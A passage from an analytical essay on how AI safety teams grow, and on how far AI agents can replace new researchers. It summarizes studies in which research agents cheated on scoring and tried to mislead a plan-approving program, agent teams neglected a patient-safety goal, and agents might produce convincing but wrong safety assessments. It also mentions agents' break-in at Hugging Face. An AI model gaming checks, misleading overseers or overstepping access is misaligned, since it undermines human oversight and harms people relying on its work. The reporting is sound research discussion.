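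More staff would not solve the institute's problems with access either, because a larger team still could not test models that companies withhold. The institute has no regulatory powers, and companies do not tell it how they train their best models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

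### Growth and departures in company safety teams

AI companies do not publish figures showing how fast their safety teams have grown, and the two outside estimates for Anthropic count different things.

The evidence about where Anthropic found its senior people is better. In the same online discussion about METR's staff, Barnes listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had already worked on technical safety for several years. Twenty-one came from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine came from universities or nonprofits. Barnes expected to be wrong about roughly two of the names and thought there might be as many again who were less certain examples.

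Anthropic could therefore expand without waiting for all its supervisors to learn the work. Its rivals and several small organisations lost supervisors as a result. One participant in the discussion thought that Anthropic had greatly reduced the supply of experienced people elsewhere, and that Google DeepMind had done so to a lesser extent, because many of its researchers wanted to live in London anyway.

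In October 2026 Seed, the research unit of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, announced a new safety team and began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026). Seed promised the team as much computing power and research support as the groups that build its most advanced models, so the new researchers should not lose time to a shortage of chips. The team is too new to have results, and ten recruits who arrive together will have few colleagues who already know the work.

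Departures can dilute a team as much as hiring does. The table starts from the example team after its expansion, when all 20 newcomers are trained and each produces 0.7 units a month. It leaves out training and coordination.

| What happens to the team of 40 | Headcount | Monthly output | Average output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 34 units | 0.85 |
| It hires seven more newcomers | 47 | 38.9 units | 0.83 |
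| Five original researchers leave | 35 | 29 units | 0.83 |
| Five original researchers leave and five newcomers replace them | 40 | 32.5 units | 0.81 |

Losing five of the original 20 researchers lowers the average as much as hiring seven newcomers, but it reduces total output by 5 units, whereas the hiring raises it by 4.9. If the five leave during the newcomers' first six months, each of the remaining 15 has to spend 40 per cent of their time on supervision instead of 30.

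Departures in September 2026 attracted wide attention. Besides Benton and Engels, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) places these exits in a growing list of resignations over safety. Such lists cannot be used to calculate a departure rate, because newspapers rarely report when researchers stay or leave for ordinary reasons.

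Benton and Engels left because they thought AI development was too dangerous at its current speed, and both wanted to do something about it from outside. A company that wants to keep such people may have to change what it does, since higher pay would not address their complaint. This also gives independent organisations a recruiting advantage that is hard to see by comparing salaries.

### Why AI companies sped up as they grew

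Anthropic's total staff grew about 5.6-fold in 21 months, and METR estimates that its progress became about twice as fast. This suggests that fast hiring does not always overwhelm an organisation. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

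This is strong evidence against extending Brooks's law from late projects to whole companies. It is much weaker evidence that the extra people caused the speed-up, because METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI.

The exponent λ measures how well simultaneous research effort adds up, and its formula shows how much of the increase in progress could be due to hiring after accounting for AI. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, everything else raised progress by a factor of 1.2. Anthropic's research staff may have grown more slowly than its total staff, which includes sales and administration, so the table includes three possibilities for research staff growth.

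| Growth in research staff | λ if hiring caused the whole doubling | λ if hiring caused only the remaining 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 4 times | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5.6 times | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The figures in the last column are close to the lowest published estimates of λ, so the companies' growth would support the view that extra researchers add little speed. But the calculation probably understates what the new researchers contributed. Progress may become harder as a field advances, so a company may have to keep hiring just to maintain its pace, and the speed-up would then not reflect some of their work. They may also have built the tools that let AI help with the research, in which case METR's division between AI and other causes would attribute too little of the speed-up to them.

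Computing power is another part of the explanation. The industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. When a company buys chips as it hires, a new engineer can run experiments without taking chips from anyone else, and the two kinds of spending make each other more useful. Extra computing power also improves models directly.

The companies could already hire from a larger pool than safety organisations could, because many kinds of engineers and machine-learning researchers can help build AI models, while few people have experience in safety research. High pay, including shares, widened that pool further. The elasticity estimates from other fields suggest that much of the extra pay went to people who would have worked in AI anyway, though a company with rising shares could still draw them away from other employers.

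The companies also have goals that are easy to measure. According to The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed with each other on METR's chart of task lengths. A new engineer can change a training method and learn from the score whether it worked, without asking a senior colleague. Clear scores therefore reduce the need for supervision and let many small groups work separately towards the same goal.

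Some safety work has goals of this kind. The UK institute's red team knows when it has broken through a safeguard, so it could probably use many more people. Benton's former colleagues at Anthropic have a harder problem when they study whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested, because a rising score might mislead them. The companies' growth is therefore better evidence about expanding the red team than about expanding research on that question.

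### Why these expansions cannot settle the question

None of these organisations can be compared with a similar one that stayed the same size, so nobody knows what would have happened without the new hires. METR's output rose in a year when several companies had serious incidents and wanted outsiders to investigate. Anthropic's progress doubled while it also gained more staff, more computing power and better AI tools.

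Even good records might not show the effect of a modest expansion. Suppose METR's 30 people were all researchers like the example team's, producing 360 units a year. Five newcomers with a net gain of 1.8 units each would add 9 units in their first year, raising output by 2.5 per cent while staff grew by 17 per cent. If they worked at full strength from the first day, they would add 60 units, or 17 per cent. Ordinary variation in the number and size of METR's reports could hide the smaller effect, and might hide the larger one too.

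In the winter of 2022 to 2023, Redwood Research brought in a large group of junior interpretability researchers at once, which was closer to the example team's sudden expansion. There seem to be no public figures for how much of Redwood's senior researchers' time the group took up, or how much of the group's work later proved useful. Without both, nobody can say whether the programme produced more research than it displaced.

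The visible cases are also a selective sample. METR and the institute attract journalists because they succeeded, while a small group that hired badly and closed would leave few records. Much of the evidence comes from people who want to recruit more staff, and they know more about the candidates they failed to hire than about what a differently organised team might have done. Barnes blames a shortage of talent, which is good evidence that METR wanted more strong candidates but weaker evidence that it could have supervised and managed 100 of them if they had accepted.

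Large employers could use their existing headcount limits to study the effect of hiring. When two similar teams ask for new posts and the budget covers only one team's request, the employer could follow both for two years, much as Myers compared funded and unfunded scientists. It would need to record how long projects take, how much time senior researchers spend supervising, and whether other teams use the results. A handful of such pairs would provide better evidence about the effect of hiring than the growth of METR, the institute and Anthropic combined.

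## How far AI agents can replace new hires

A safety team that cannot find enough researchers can give some of its work to AI agents, models that use tools such as a code editor and a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. Agents largely remove the limits of recruiting and training people, but they do much less to reduce the time experienced researchers spend choosing the work and judging the results.

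### Which limits agents ease

A team's later hires tend to be weaker than its first, but copies of a model all have equal ability. A team can add a hundred copies in an afternoon and stop using them a week later. Copies are also easier to assess, because testing one on a set of past tasks shows how the others would do. However, copies share weaknesses, so 20 of them are likely to make the same mistake when they read a misleading result, while in a group of 20 people, one may notice the problem.

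Agents don't have to be trained individually, but they need much of the same information as a human newcomer. A model may have learned from most of the published work on a topic, but not from the team's own failed experiments or its reasons for choosing the current experiment. Someone has to write these down, after which one set of instructions serves every copy, much as Serber's lectures served hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos.

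Agents also use computing power, so a team that funds agents and experiments from the same budget has to split it between them. Agents help most with work that divides easily. They can also shorten some steps that have to happen in order, such as writing code and then analysing the data, but they don't make a week-long training run finish sooner.

The remaining limit is supervision. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, expected AI to take over one type of task after another while people moved to the tasks that were left. Leike said AI would have to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks to multiply research output by a very large factor.

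This is Amdahl's law applied to a researcher's working hours. Suppose agents take over a share a of the work, and each hour of that work still costs a researcher v hours for instructions and checking. Agents then multiply output per researcher by

1/(1 − a + av).

| Share of the work agents do (a) | Output per researcher if agents need no human time | Output per researcher if v is 10% |
|---|---|---|
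| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times |

If v is 10 per cent, output can rise at most tenfold, however much of the work agents do. Experienced researchers can therefore supervise only a limited number of agents, as is also true of newcomers. Newcomers gradually need less guidance and may become supervisors themselves, whereas an agent improves only when its developer trains a better model or the team gives it better instructions and tools.

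### Research tasks at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents, working unaided, had succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more, for technical questions and environments, from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The last column applies each rate to an imaginary three-hour task. If a failed attempt is worthless and a researcher must then do the task, delegating saves time only when giving instructions and checking the work take less than the success rate times three hours.

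| Type of task | Success rate | Longest worthwhile time for instructions and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | 52 minutes |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% | 45 minutes |

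The low rate for environments matters to safety teams because building realistic tests is a large part of METR's and the UK AI Security Institute's work. Checking agents' work can also take a long time. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

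These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from a change in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The rate would rise even without better agents if researchers had learned which tasks to keep for themselves, but it would understate the agents' progress if researchers now delegate harder work.

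In a survey, OpenAI staff said they would give up a median of 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep AI agents for three months. If 12 researchers with agents produce as much as 20 without, agents multiply each person's output by 1.67. The example team's original 20 researchers would then produce about 33 units a month, slightly more than the 30.2 the team reaches by hiring 20 more people and working as one group. The factor is smaller if losing colleagues reduces output by less than their share of the headcount. With λ at 0.5, it would be 1.29, and the team would produce about 26 units a month. The survey question was hypothetical, and most of the 101 respondents do not work on safety.

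On a question that compared agents with a new hire more directly, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Few employers face that choice, since a new engineer can use current models.

Agents are expensive when researchers use them this much. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than the highest salary METR was advertising. OpenAI runs its own models, but a nonprofit that pays list prices may have to choose between agents and salaries.

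People still choose most of the research direction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that high-level planning was a tiny share of what agents produced, and that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Infobae reports that some researchers who worked on the initial training of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. Those who worked on safety monitoring attributed every main idea to people. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long.

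Anthropic staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, according to the passages of METR's assessment that thezvi quotes. There were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Agents can also reduce the work of supervising new hires. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. In the example team's first year, supervising the 20 newcomers reduces output by 48 units. If agents answered enough questions to cut that loss by a third, the first-year gain from hiring would rise from 36 units to 52.

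### Agents that repair known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could do a complete piece of safety research. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests that use a trick to get past safeguards (jailbreaks)
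- following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and tried it on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents posted their results to a shared forum before trying again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test data, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

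The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two tests, closing 64 per cent of one gap and 4 per cent of the other gives a score of 16 per cent, while an ordinary average would give 34. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

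The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and all had published on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

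The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not see a result and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about two points, the best would look about five points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had only weak results to beat. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that people should choose what to measure, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the best ones.

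The experiment also offers evidence about research taste. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well. This suggests that once a team has a good test, it may not need an experienced person to suggest methods. But people had already chosen the ten failures and built the scoring system, and much of the judgement is needed for those steps.

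The agents also tended to try similar methods. In the work on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic approach. The scores still rose, but this similarity shows why a thousand copies of a model may explore fewer directions than a thousand people.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the test, or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The agents did not try hard to avoid detection, so this is weak evidence about agents that would.

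In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, close to the released version's 72 per cent. The agent was trying to raise its score on this kind of audit, whereas Anthropic's training had many other aims, so the result does not mean an agent could replace that training.

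Chen and colleagues expect three difficulties in extending the method. Agents cannot work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes. An agent that pursues a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring. The results may also not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to check.

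### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could lead people to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe, even if no agent intends harm.

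The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in predictable ways. One is interpreting test results. Developers cannot safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a disaster, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and someone must decide how well this evidence predicts the model's behaviour in real use.

Combining the evidence is also difficult, because the overall assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper is correct on its own terms. Suppose a team thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rely on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the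 odds are 2 to 1 and the risk is 33 per cent.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Some will be mistakes that no human would make, such as giving a test of hidden goals a file name that reveals its purpose to the model. Agents trained the same way will share assumptions, and they will produce more research than anyone can review carefully. Eventually they may use arguments that people cannot follow.

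Other sciences correct many errors by trying things and seeing what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that this feedback can be unsafe to collect in alignment research. A team training a model to write better code can test it by running the code, but if a team wrongly believes a powerful model is safe, it may learn of its mistake only after the model has caused harm.

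Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but they could not easily tell whether it had. They could instead split a hard question into easier ones, for example by having two agents argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Some of the easier questions would still need judgement, and existing methods cannot reliably combine answers that depend on the same assumptions.

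Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more optimistic about research that experiments or formal proofs can test. In 2025 he argued that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He argued that agents could do much of this research and use the results to improve methods for checking the rest. He agrees that conceptual work is harder to evaluate, and that researchers disagree about which existing work is good.

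Some readers of Bowkis and colleagues' paper thought people would not be so easily misled. One expected researchers to know that agents' work contains errors and to trust it less, so millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands written by humans. On this view, the main loss would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. An engineer who verifies AI in physical systems replied that teams can list the situations that matter and measure how many they have tested, which lets them check part of the judgement, but conceded that this would not solve the problem of pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumption.

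How much people discount the evidence may depend on the pressure they are under to release a model. A research group can wait for a result it trusts, but a company with a model ready to sell has a reason to accept a convincing report. The argument is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, because they used fixed tests to judge whether their agents had succeeded. It is harder to determine how much those tests reveal about a more capable model, and improvements in agents' ability to pass them do not settle this.

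### When nobody in a team of agents is responsible

Adding agents brings back some of the difficulties of a large human team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

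Nobody could meet both the goal for saving lives and the goal for saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals, and single agents gave more weight to saving lives.

A typical team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 35 to 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had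 gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour on one task therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents in a group leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program and less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to about 4 points. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

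Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chats helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. A similar arrangement also worked best in a separate set of tasks on writing consulting proposals, at least for Claude Opus 4.1, which had a clear gap there.

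The study covered only Claude models, and even the best remedy left one of them 8 points behind a single agent on the news task. Still, the remedy takes little effort, and a safety team could use it now. A team with many agents probably also needs at least one person who understands how all the parts fit together, because somebody has to decide what the written requirements should be.

### What happens to junior posts

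The employers who spoke to MATS Research in late 2025 said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones. An experienced engineer could see that an agent had designed a program badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accepted the code, and someone later had to rewrite it. Agents have improved a lot since then and may make fewer such mistakes, but OpenAI's staff still report that agents need close supervision.

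Employers expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. At the time, most still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research programme. A majority of the technical organisations expected people who could create new programmes to become more valuable within two years, because agents would do more of the daily work.

Replacing new hires with AI agents could reduce the future supply of supervisors. If a fifth of supervisors and trainees leave every two years, cutting each supervisor's trainees from two to one lowers maximum growth from 55 to 26 per cent a year. If each supervisor trains only one person every eight years, the number of supervisors stops growing.

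Each employer has a reason to use agents instead of hiring juniors, because an agent can do a junior's tasks now and the resulting shortage of seniors appears only years later. Agents might also speed up juniors' training. A junior who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take sees more ideas succeed and fail, which may be how people develop research taste. But juniors will learn less if the agent also chooses the experiments and explains the results. Supervisors could ask juniors to predict each result and to find the faults in an agent's work before seeing a colleague's answer.

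The value of training people also depends on how soon agents acquire the same judgement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 21 months before someone who starts three years of training in December 2026 would finish. If OpenAI succeeds and its system can judge safety research well, the training may come too late to matter much. But there may be too few people who can check the system's work if it still needs checking.

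### Which hires become more valuable

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, now at Anthropic, argues that agents will do most safety research. During 2025, Claude came to write almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team and do most of the reading of model transcripts. Versions from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onward also passed the interview in which the team asks job candidates to come up with research ideas. Leike expects the remaining progress to be gradual, so that safeguards can improve along with the models. Carlsmith adds that people may be too slow. If agents greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI while safety research still waits for humans, that research may not be finished in time.

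On this view, a safety team should hire people who can put agents to work. These hires would build tests that agents can improve against, run the computing systems and keep agents from cheating, though agents would gradually take over these jobs too.

The opposing view is that human judgement will remain the limit because nobody knows how to train agents to judge research that people judge badly. Leike partly agrees and thinks research taste might become the bottleneck. A team that expects this should look for people who can tell whether a test measures the right thing and whether ten papers provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

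OpenAI's staffing suggests that agents have not yet reduced the need for safety researchers. The time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires. Some of the increase may reflect new problems, since the company was also responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Whichever view is right, people who can only run experiments that others have designed are losing value fastest. The example team's 20 recruits were such people, each eventually producing 0.7 units a month. Suppose agents can produce as much research as the team can check, and an experienced researcher needs 0.2 months to check one unit, including time wasted on work that turns out to be wrong. One more person who can check the research well then adds five units a month, about seven times as much as a recruit. If agents can eventually check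 each other's work reliably, that person adds much less, and computing power may limit the team instead.
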